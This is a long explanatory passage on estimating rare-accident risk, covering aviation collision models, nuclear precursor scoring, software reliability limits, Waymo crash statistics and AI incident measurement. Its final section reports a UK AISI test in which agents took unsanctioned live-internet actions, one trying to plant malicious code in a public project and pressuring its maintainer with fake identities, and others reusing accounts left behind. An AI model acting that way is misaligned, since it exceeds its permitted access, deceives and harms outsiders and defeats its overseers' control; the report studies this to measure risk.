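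Analysts estimate the chance of vertical overlap from data on how accurately aircraft keep their height. The National Bureau of Standards divided the errors into those from the system that senses air pressure, the altimeter and the pilot's response. Crews and controllers cannot see a pressure error, because the altimeter and the transponder both use the same wrong pressure. Monitoring stations therefore measure the aircraft's true height and compare it with the height of its assigned pressure level at that moment. Analysts then fit a probability distribution to the errors and calculate how often two aircraft's errors would together eliminate the 1,000 feet of separation between them.

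The estimated chance of vertical overlap depends heavily on how common very large height errors are. Suppose each aircraft's height error has a standard deviation of 100 feet, and the aircraft are 50 feet tall. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of overlap is about 1 in 100 billion, which easily meets the requirement. If they follow a double exponential distribution, with the same standard deviation but more very large errors, the chance is about 4 in a million, more than 200 times the allowed maximum. An analyst with a few thousand measurements may not be able to rule out either distribution.

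Most of the estimated risk now comes from operational errors, such as a crew climbing through a level without clearance. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) puts the technical risk for 2023 at 0.101 fatal accidents per billion flight hours and the operational risk at 1.41. The total is less than a third of the target. But estimates of operational risk rely on reports of aircraft at the wrong height, which may miss some deviations. If crews and controllers reported fewer than about 29% of them, the true total would be above the target.

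Accident records cannot confirm that an airspace meets ICAO's target of 5 accidents per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take 600 million flight hours without an accident, or about 61 years at the FAA's figure for American traffic. According to *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, the target applies separately to each dimension (vertical, lateral and longitudinal), not to all three combined, and the targets for other types of accident have many gaps and inconsistencies.

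Analysts have also used recorded events to estimate how often the last barrier will fail. *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used recent events to estimate the collision risk from two known problems with the collision avoidance system. The result was one collision every 9.5 years, or 7.6 per billion flight hours, more than seven times the tolerable rate for equipment faults. Regulators later required airlines to install revised software, so later accident records cannot show whether the estimate was right.

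### Causal models of the whole system

Reich's model covers one type of accident. Three larger models try to cover most of the ways in which a flight can end badly.

**CATS.** In October 1992 a Boeing 747 freighter crashed into an apartment complex in Amsterdam, and the Netherlands began to regulate the risk to people living near airports. In 2001 its parliament required a model of the causes of accidents as well as their frequency. *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (Netherlands Ministry of Transport, 2009) describes the resulting model, known as CATS, which was completed in 2008.

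The model has 33 event trees, which its developers call event sequence diagrams. Under each branch is a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If a failure needs two independent causes at once, the fault tree multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several independent causes is enough, the probability is

*P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(cause 1)) × (1 − P(cause 2)) × …*

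A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, then joins all the trees, so that a factor such as crew fatigue can affect many branches at once.

One tree covers spatial disorientation, in which a pilot misjudges the aircraft's position or motion. It occurs on 8.36 of every 100 million flights, and the crew fails to keep control in 38.3% of these cases. Multiplying the two gives 3.2 accidents per 100 million flights, or about one in 31 million.

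The modellers identified the causes by working through accident reports barrier by barrier. In August 2000 the captain of a Gulf Air Airbus A320 broke off an approach to Bahrain on a moonless night. He wrongly sensed that the nose was rising and pushed it 15 degrees down at only 1,000 feet. He did not use the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude, and he responded to the ground warning only by raising the flaps. The first officer did not challenge him effectively.

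The share of each cause comes from ten accidents like this. With ten accidents, a cause that appears in three has a 95% interval of 7% to 65% for its share. The input for incorrect use of the autopilot comes from a single accident, and the top of its 90% range is nearly 100 times the bottom.

The modellers calibrated CATS from the top down, dividing the historical total for each type of accident among its causes. The model therefore reproduces the past accident rate by construction. Making the links between events explicit changed the totals, so the modellers had to adjust the model to restore them. They also needed to recalibrate it after adding the influence of management, but had not finished when the project ended.

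The ministry says independent validation was impossible because the modellers had used all the available data to build the model. It left case studies and comparisons with similar models to a later project.

A rough check against Boeing's later figures suggests that the CATS rate is too high for today's jets. At that rate, the 277 million departures in 2016–2025 would have had about nine accidents from spatial disorientation alone, but Boeing records six fatal accidents from loss of control in flight, whatever the cause. The difference is unsurprising because the CATS rate describes an older fleet and includes turboprops. With numbers this small, chance could also explain much of the gap.

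CATS produced some useful rankings. A pilot's failure to use the attitude instrument was a more common cause of disorientation than a fault in the instrument. Preliminary results also suggested that fatigue was a major concern.

**The Integrated Risk Picture.** EUROCONTROL published this model in 2006 to show the risks linked to air traffic management in Europe in 2005 and 2012. It used the same top-down calibration, and CATS borrowed its fault trees for collisions. Those fault trees allow for dependence by including events that disable several barriers at once, whereas CATS handles most dependence in its Bayesian network. A single year's accidents could not have tested the model's predictions for 2012, because airliner collisions are so rare that a year without one is likely under almost any plausible estimate of the risk.

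The FAA built the Integrated Safety Assessment Model by adapting both European models to American conditions. It wanted to compare the effects of proposed changes, which can reduce one risk and increase another. For example, switching the landing direction more often would reduce overruns caused by tailwinds, but the extra switches could confuse crews and controllers and cause more runway incursions.

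In *Quantifying Risk in Commercial Aviation with Fault Trees and Event Sequence Diagrams*, Dillon-Merrill, Bier and colleagues (2014) describe the model when it had 35 event trees and 4,552 fault tree nodes. The team took 30 trees from the Dutch work and added five, including one for landing on a taxiway. It also added possible accidents that might not have happened yet, whereas the European models used only accidents that had occurred.

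At that stage, the fault trees did not account for most dependencies between events. For instance, a landing gear fault can make a crew abandon a take-off and also reduce the braking they need to stop. The European models had "luck" nodes for cases where aircraft avoid a collision even though everyone involved has made mistakes. The FAA team left these out at first, then added a node to some trees for whether the crew or driver had to act to avoid a collision.

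Experts checked the FAA model by tracing past accidents through its trees. This can reveal missing paths but does not test the probabilities, which the team had not finished estimating. Zare Noghabi and Shortle (2017) later described the probabilities as point estimates (single values without ranges) based on historical incidents and accidents.

The model already included the paths to two later accidents. The 2025 Washington collision fits its tree for aircraft on a collision course, and the 2026 LaGuardia collision fits its tree for runway incursions that involve a conflict. But two collisions are too few to test whether the model's probabilities are right. Because those probabilities are national averages, they also could not have shown which airport was most at risk.

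### Objections to the large models

**Expert judgement.** Many of the inputs are opinions, which is a fair criticism. In the CATS model of flight crews, experts estimated every link between factors such as training, fatigue and error. The modellers said they should ideally have consulted more experts, and they could not find a definition of safety culture precise enough for different experts to estimate the same thing. They argued that most decisions about safety spending already depend on expert opinion, which is just as uncertain. A model at least records the assumptions so that other people can challenge them.

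**Missing paths.** A model cannot estimate the risk of a sequence that nobody thought of. When experts reviewed the FAA's trees, most of their suggestions were additions. The CATS team accepted that some causes would remain unknown, but argued that users should investigate unexpected results because these could reveal others.

A figure like 8.36 in 100 million looks far more certain than it is. The CATS team acknowledged that errors of a factor of 1.5 soon add up to orders of magnitude. Six such errors in the same direction would make a result about 11 times too high or too low.

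Calibrating a model to the correct total risk does not ensure that it correctly predicts the effect of a change. In the runway example, if new training halved the crews' failure rate in clear weather, the collision risk would fall by about 10%, because most collisions happen in fog. A model that treated the barriers as independent would predict a fall of 35%, even after calibration to the correct total of one collision in 20 years. The CATS team warned of this problem, which matters because the models are meant for comparing possible changes.

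The best argument for modelling is that new systems have no accident record. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Risk-based modeling to support NextGen concept assessment and validation* (2013) argues that safety analysis should start while a system is still a concept. At that stage, a model with known flaws may be the only way to compare designs, and it can be useful if it ranks them in the same order under several sets of assumptions.

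### How the nuclear industry rates precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has rated individual events at power plants since 1979, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts mark the failed equipment as unavailable in a model of the plant, then calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

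Suppose a plant loses outside power, its emergency generators fail 1 time in 100, and the backup cooling then fails 1 time in 50. The event scores 1 in 5,000. If one generator was already broken and the others fail to supply enough power 1 time in 10, the same event scores 1 in 500. The score depends on how much protection remained, even if nothing else went wrong.

The FAA would usually give two runway incursions with the same miss distance the same grade, even if a warning had worked in one and only luck had prevented a collision in the other. A nuclear-style system would score them differently. The European risk classification is closer to the nuclear approach, but it does not calculate a probability for the particular airport.

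Later operating experience also provides a partial check on the nuclear estimates. The programme's first report, published in 1982, covered 1969–1979 and implied roughly one core-damage accident in every 200 to 600 reactor-years. Since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plants have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another. Even at one accident per 600 reactor-years, the chance of this would be about 1 in 800. Either the early estimate was too high, or the changes made after Three Mile Island greatly reduced the risk, or both. The record alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

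### A direct estimate for Washington

With enough near misses and at least one accident, an analyst can estimate the probability of an accident per near miss by dividing accidents by near misses, without modelling each barrier. At Washington, the NTSB reports 348 encounters within 500 feet on the two helicopter routes. With one collision, the estimate is 1 in 348 per encounter, with an exact 95% interval of 1 in 63 to 1 in 13,700. If the count leaves out two years of traffic, as its monthly average suggests, the full total would be about 480 and the estimate 1 in 480, a trivial change compared with the width of the interval.

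This estimate adds nothing to what we know about the collision rate at Washington, because multiplying 348 encounters by 1 in 348 gives back the one collision. A looser definition of an encounter would raise the count and lower the probability per encounter, but their product would still be one collision.

The estimate is useful for assessing other airports. An airport with two such encounters a month could expect a collision about every 14 years, with a range of 2.6 to about 570 years, if its barriers are as good as Washington's were. The number of encounters cannot show whether they are.

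The FAA could have used the same method to see the risk before the accident. After 347 encounters without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 116 for the chance of a collision per encounter. At 67 encounters a year, the record was therefore compatible with a collision as often as every 21 months.

Calculating a rate because an accident has just happened also biases it upwards. Suppose 50 airports each had 348 encounters, and the true chance of a collision was 1 in 10,000 per encounter. The chance of a collision at one or more of the airports would be 82%, and investigators would then study the airport where it happened. They would estimate a rate of 1 in 348, about 29 times too high. To correct this, they would need to include the airports without a collision, which requires comparable encounter counts from all 50.

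Stopping the count at the first accident adds to the bias. If the true chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000 per encounter, and an analyst always counts encounters until the first collision and divides one by the total, the average estimate is about nine times too high.

### Estimating collisions from miss distances

Extreme value methods estimate accident risk without accident data, by using how close the near misses came. An analyst takes all the encounters below some distance, fits a curve to them (usually the generalized Pareto distribution, which describes the extreme end of many kinds of data) and extends it to the distance at which the aircraft would touch. The NTSB reports 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet, so halving the distance divided the number by 11.7. If the same ratio held at shorter distances, there would be about 30 encounters within 250 feet, 2.5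 within 125 feet and 0.2 within 62 feet.

A regional jet and a Black Hawk would collide only if their centres came within about 50 to 100 feet of each other, depending on the angle between them. The curve implies 0.1 collisions over the period at 50 feet and 1.2 at 100 feet. If the period is the 62 months that the averages imply, that is one collision every 52 years at 50 feet or every 4.5 years at 100 feet. The estimate cannot be much more precise with only two counts. With the distance of every encounter, an analyst could try several starting thresholds and check whether the answer stays roughly the same.

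The forecast also assumes that the closest passes arise in the same way as the wider ones. In many encounters at Washington, a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and deliberately kept clear of it. A collision is more likely when a pilot has not seen the other aircraft or is watching the wrong one. If neither crew reacts, the miss distance is largely random, and the number of encounters within a given distance should fall only about fourfold when that distance is halved.

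Suppose 20 of the 348 encounters were of this unseen kind. The counts at 500 and 1,000 feet would not change, but the forecast number of encounters within 62 feet would rise from 0.2 to about 0.5, and the 20 unseen encounters would account for most of the forecast. An analyst who knew which crews had seen each other could fit the two groups separately, but the FAA's radar systems do not record this.

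## Showing that a failure is rare before it has happened

Regulators have to approve a new aircraft system before it has a service record, and its most serious possible failure may never have happened. They require any system failure that would normally destroy the aircraft or kill several people to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. No practical test can show a rate that low, so engineers must support the claim in other ways. Driverless cars pose a similar problem, but they now drive enough miles for part of the risk to be measured directly.

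### Where one in a billion comes from

The number grew out of the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

*1 in 1 million × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour*

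The limit therefore applies to each type of failure separately. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance that a failure at the limit happens at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%. The limit is strict, but if 100 types of failure each only just met it, the worldwide jet fleet covered by Boeing's summary would have had about 60 catastrophic system failures in the roughly 600 million hours it flew in 2016–2025. The fleet had 31 fatal accidents from all causes, so real systems must do much better than the limit or have far fewer ways to fail catastrophically.

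With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. It also does not accept a calculated probability below the limit as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

By the rule of three, showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. The worldwide jet fleet flew about 78 million hours in 2025. At that rate, the test would take about 38 years even if every jet carried the system.

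### Why software is harder

An engineer can test a hundred pumps, measure how often they wear out, and calculate the chance that two separate pumps fail on the same flight. Software, which does not wear out, fails when an unusual combination of inputs triggers a design mistake, and every copy contains the same mistake.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, a limit ten times stricter than the FAA's. A single copy that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and complex flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

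A program's failure rate falls as developers test it and fix the bugs they find. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this fall and extends it. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability had dropped from 98% per input to under 0.1% after six fixes. The curve implied that developers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

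Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent bugs first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

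**Independent versions.** Another approach is to have three teams write the same program and let the three versions vote. If each version fails with probability *p* per calculation, and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about

*3 × p²*

With *p* at one in a million and one calculation per second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours. This result assumes independence, which no feasible test can confirm. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, independence would imply a joint failure about once in 3 billion hours. But if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures.

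Experiments on less reliable programs can disprove the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard and separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. Fog similarly makes mistakes more likely for both a controller and a crew.

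**Prior belief.** Engineers usually have reasons to trust a program before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine an earlier belief with new evidence, to see how much this helps. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, and who has seen *t₀* hours without a failure,

*chance of another t hours without a failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and a 0.1% chance of running another million. An observer could still conclude that the program would probably last a million hours, but in one example the observer would need to have given it a 46% chance of doing so before the test, so the test would have added almost nothing to their confidence.

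A good record with earlier projects helps only a little more. If a development method has met the requirement in ten projects out of ten, the chance that it will do so again is 11 in 12. Reaching 99.9% would take about 1,000 successes, and nobody could have verified that even the first ten projects met the requirement. Mathematical proof is limited because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real aircraft.

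### What engineers do instead

For complex systems, the FAA accepts a process called development assurance. Developers write down every requirement, check that the list is complete and correct, verify the design against it, and ensure that a fault in one part cannot spread. The checks are more rigorous when a failure could have more serious consequences. This process reduces mistakes but does not produce a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting software reliability because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

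Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. A British guideline for nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can demonstrate that rate with about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible for an emergency shutdown system because they can trigger it repeatedly. Other safeguards have to provide the rest of the protection the plant needs.

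Testing takes less time when a program can be tested faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program needing one input a month, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, could be shown to meet their requirement in 16 days. A flight control program needs at least ten inputs a second in flight, so testing cannot run faster than real use.

The usual reply to these arguments is that the methods evidently work. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era numbers because it judges the safety achieved in service acceptable, and the low accident rate of modern jets supports that judgment. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products prove extremely reliable, but say that nobody can know this about a product until it has been used a great deal.

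Even if a particular failure had never occurred in the worldwide fleet's 600 million flight hours, the upper limit on its rate would still be 5 per billion hours, five times the requirement. That record also covers only existing designs. Regulators approved the 737 MAX under the same approach, and its software contributed to two crashes in five months. The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out Congress's instruction, given after those crashes, to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly.

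Some researchers are more optimistic about prediction. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, argues that it can increase trust in critical software, using the Space Shuttle's flight software as his example. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, because the Shuttles spent only about 32,000 hours in space in total and did not need nearly as low a failure rate as an airliner does.

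Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, propose that experts state how confident they are in a claim as well as the claim itself. A small doubt can greatly raise the expected failure rate. For example, an expert who is 99% sure that a failure rate is below one in a billion, but thinks it could otherwise be one in a million, should expect an average rate of about 11 in a billion, with about 10 of the 11 coming from the 1% of doubt.

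### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Cars face a less demanding comparison. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 30 miles per hour, that is about 330 times the aircraft limit. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the death rate in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel:

*3 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles without a death*

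A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour without a fatal crash, would need about 12.5 years to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. The 2016 RAND report "Driving to Safety" concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

Commercial service has since made such mileage achievable. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding about 50 million a quarter, so it would have passed 275 million in early July.

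That did not settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so its record includes a death from January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. With one death, the distance needed to show a lower death rate than the national one rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's figures cover only city streets.

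### Which outcomes are common enough to test

Waymo compares itself with human drivers on more frequent outcomes. The table shows counts calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals cover the reduction and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
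| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Death | Not given separately | About 3, at the national rate | Too few to test | |

Chance cannot explain the first three differences. Waymo also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. These collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

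The reduction in serious crashes has grown with each report. It was 85% in a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, then 92% in Waymo's report on 170 million miles and 94% in Waymo's (2026) report on 220 million. This increase is weak evidence that the cars improved, because each total includes the earlier miles and there are so few serious crashes that one more or one fewer noticeably changes the percentage.

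### How fair the human benchmark is

Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes and the miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal government. For injury crashes, Waymo corrects the human rate using a government estimate that 32% go unreported. It doesn't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so human drivers probably look safer on those measures than they are.

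Critics also object that the human average used for comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly reflect Waymo's automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that overall totals can give too little weight to unusual cases and minor incidents.

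Miles are also a flawed measure of exposure. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which makes the injury rate per mile look better, but they still expose other road users to risk. Recalculating the reduction in injury crashes under other assumptions shows how much the result depends on them.

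| Comparison | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Phoenix's human rate used for every city | 65% |
| Human drivers with half the average crash rate | 64% |
| Waymo's crashes divided by half its miles, to leave out empty driving | 64% |
| Last two changes together | 29% |

The "half" in the last three rows is an assumption, although Hubbard's figure supports it for empty miles. Waymo has an advantage in every row, but its size depends on whether Waymo would replace average drivers or careful ones.

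An outside analysis found a similar result. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021–2024 with human driving in the same areas. Its researchers read 736 federal reports on crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

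TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. These rates imply only about 64 Waymo crashes, which gives a 95% interval of 60% to 76% for the 68% reduction. The reduction also depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report, but they would have had to miss two-thirds of the reportable Waymo crashes for the two rates to be equal. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

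IIHS's analysis is independent, but it relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies do not have to publish comparable figures, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

### When the roads or the software change

The 271 million miles provide little evidence about roads they do not include. In November 2026 California suspended Waymo's driverless service on freeways after its cars entered closed lanes and one tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision, so California acted on precursors rather than on a crash.

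Software updates raise the same difficulty even on familiar streets. Waymo recently updated how its cars obey police hand signals, after one failed to retain an officer's stop order and hit another vehicle. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only a long period without failures can show that it has not. On the strictest view, miles driven before an update do not count as evidence that the updated software is safe.

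The FAA takes a less drastic approach to modified aircraft. The applicant assesses which parts of the original safety analysis the change affects, and can keep the rest. Miles driven before the hand-signal update would still be evidence about how the cars avoid rear-end collisions, provided that the update did not change that behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini add that this requires the connections between parts to be simple and well understood. If a developer retrains a neural network that handles most of the driving, it is hard to tell which old miles still apply. Developers of language models have the same problem.

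An analyst can give old miles partial credit:

*effective miles = miles on the new version + weight × earlier miles*

Suppose a new version has driven 15 million of the 271 million miles, and neither version has been involved in a death. If the earlier miles count in full, the upper limit is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the human average. If they count for a tenth, the limit is 7.4, almost seven times the average. The result depends almost entirely on this weight, which somebody has to choose.

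Measuring more frequent outcomes requires less borrowed evidence. Waymo currently drives 15 million miles in about four weeks, which should produce about ten injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change in that time. Detecting a doubling in serious-injury crashes would take more than 700 million miles, or almost four years at the current pace.

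The cumulative figures would hide such a change. If the injury crash rate had doubled during the most recent 50 million miles, the published reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Crash counts and miles for each software version would show it much sooner.

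## Measuring the safety of general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text and code. They also increasingly work as agents, using software tools and the internet to complete tasks with little supervision. Their failures range from bad advice to attacks on other people's computers. Databases of these failures are growing quickly but rarely record how much people use the models. The failures people fear most have not happened yet.

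### What counts as an AI incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors compile mainly from news reports, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that searches news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

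As with airline accidents, the number of AI incidents counted depends on how an incident is defined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions.

| Definition | What counts | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Included |
| OECD incident | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Excluded |
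| EU "serious incident" | Similar, but most kinds of harm must be serious | Excluded |
| California "critical safety incident" | Harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it | Only if a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |

California also excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted California's definition in a law that takes effect in 2027.

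The EU's rules have the same weakness as an aviation accident count that leaves out near-accidents. If a model recommends a lethal dose and a nurse catches it, the rules don't count a serious incident, although the model made the same error as it would have if the patient had died. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft guidance treats misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions, but they become serious incidents only if they lead to one of the listed harms. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little more willing to file one.

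Even with an agreed definition, it is unclear how many incidents to count when one model harms many people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched AIID for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 2025 entries were about individual people and three were about safety tests, so most of the cases probably came from the other three, which summarized many conversations. From 2024 to 2025, the number of entries rose sixfold and the number of cases at least five-thousandfold.

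### Why the totals do not give a rate

AIID's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. That rise is too large to be explained by chance, but it could come from more use of AI, more news coverage or more harm per use. Assuming reporting habits stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if use doubled, but rose by 20% if use grew by 30%. Mengesha and colleagues would call the first trend "mitigating" and the second "escalating", and they recommend estimating harm and exposure separately before choosing a label. They note that for most kinds of AI harm, figures for use do not exist or are not public.

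Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers driverless cars the one field of AI that largely avoids this problem, because companies and regulators record miles as well as crashes. To test AIID, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used it alone to infer which phase driverless-car incidents were in at different times, then compared the result with the reports that companies must file in California. Agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AIID may do better on other subjects, but most of them have no mandatory reports to check it against.

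The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* works around the missing exposure data by tracking each topic's share of news coverage. That share can show what journalists are paying attention to, but not how often AI causes harm.

General-purpose models have several possible units of exposure, none of them clearly right.

| Exposure | What it treats as equal | Effect on comparisons |
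|---|---|---|
| Conversations | A one-line question and an exchange of thousands of messages | Makes services with long conversations look more dangerous |
| Tokens (words or pieces of words) | Every piece of text | Makes wordy models look safer |
| Agent hours | Every hour of work | Makes slow agents look safer |
| Agent actions | Reading a file and deleting it | Makes agents that work in many small steps look safer |
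| Tasks | A five-minute task and a week-long one | Suits comparisons of agents doing the same work |

Suppose two agents each cause one serious failure per 10,000 tasks, but one takes 50 actions per task and the other takes 200. The first fails once per 500,000 actions and the second once per 2 million, so the second looks four times safer per action, although a customer faces the same risk when assigning a task to either one. For agents, the task is therefore the closest equivalent of a departure. For chatbots, the number of users may matter as much as the number of conversations, because some of the alleged harm to vulnerable people built up over months of messages.

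### Ten test runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

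For *k* runs with such actions out of *n*, a spreadsheet gives the exact 95% limits as

*lower limit = BETA.INV(0.025, k, n − k + 1)*

*upper limit = BETA.INV(0.975, k + 1, n − k)*

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
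| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be significant (p = 0.02) if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity. If the ten runs counted as only three independent events, the interval for the overall share would widen to roughly 2–24%.

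None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, because AISI deliberately removed some of the barriers. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to test the limits of what the models could do. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so the agents wrongly believed they could not solve the challenge within its rules. AISI says the models are not sold in this configuration and there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

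To estimate a rate for ordinary use, an analyst would need at least two more numbers:

*rate in ordinary use = share of tasks with similar conditions × 8% × chance that the filters fail*

If one agent task in 10,000 resembled the test and the filters stopped 99% of such behaviour, there would be about one case per 12 million tasks. If one in 1,000 did and the filters stopped 90%, there would be one per 120,000. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and nobody outside the companies has the data to choose between them.

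The runs are better evidence when treated as precursors. Like the nuclear industry, AISI asked how much protection remained, and in several cases it found a narrow margin that depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier. The incident probably would not count under the EU and California definitions, because it caused no identified harm and the agent deceived outsiders rather than its developer. AIID's definition probably covers it, because it includes near harm.

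### Near misses found after the fact

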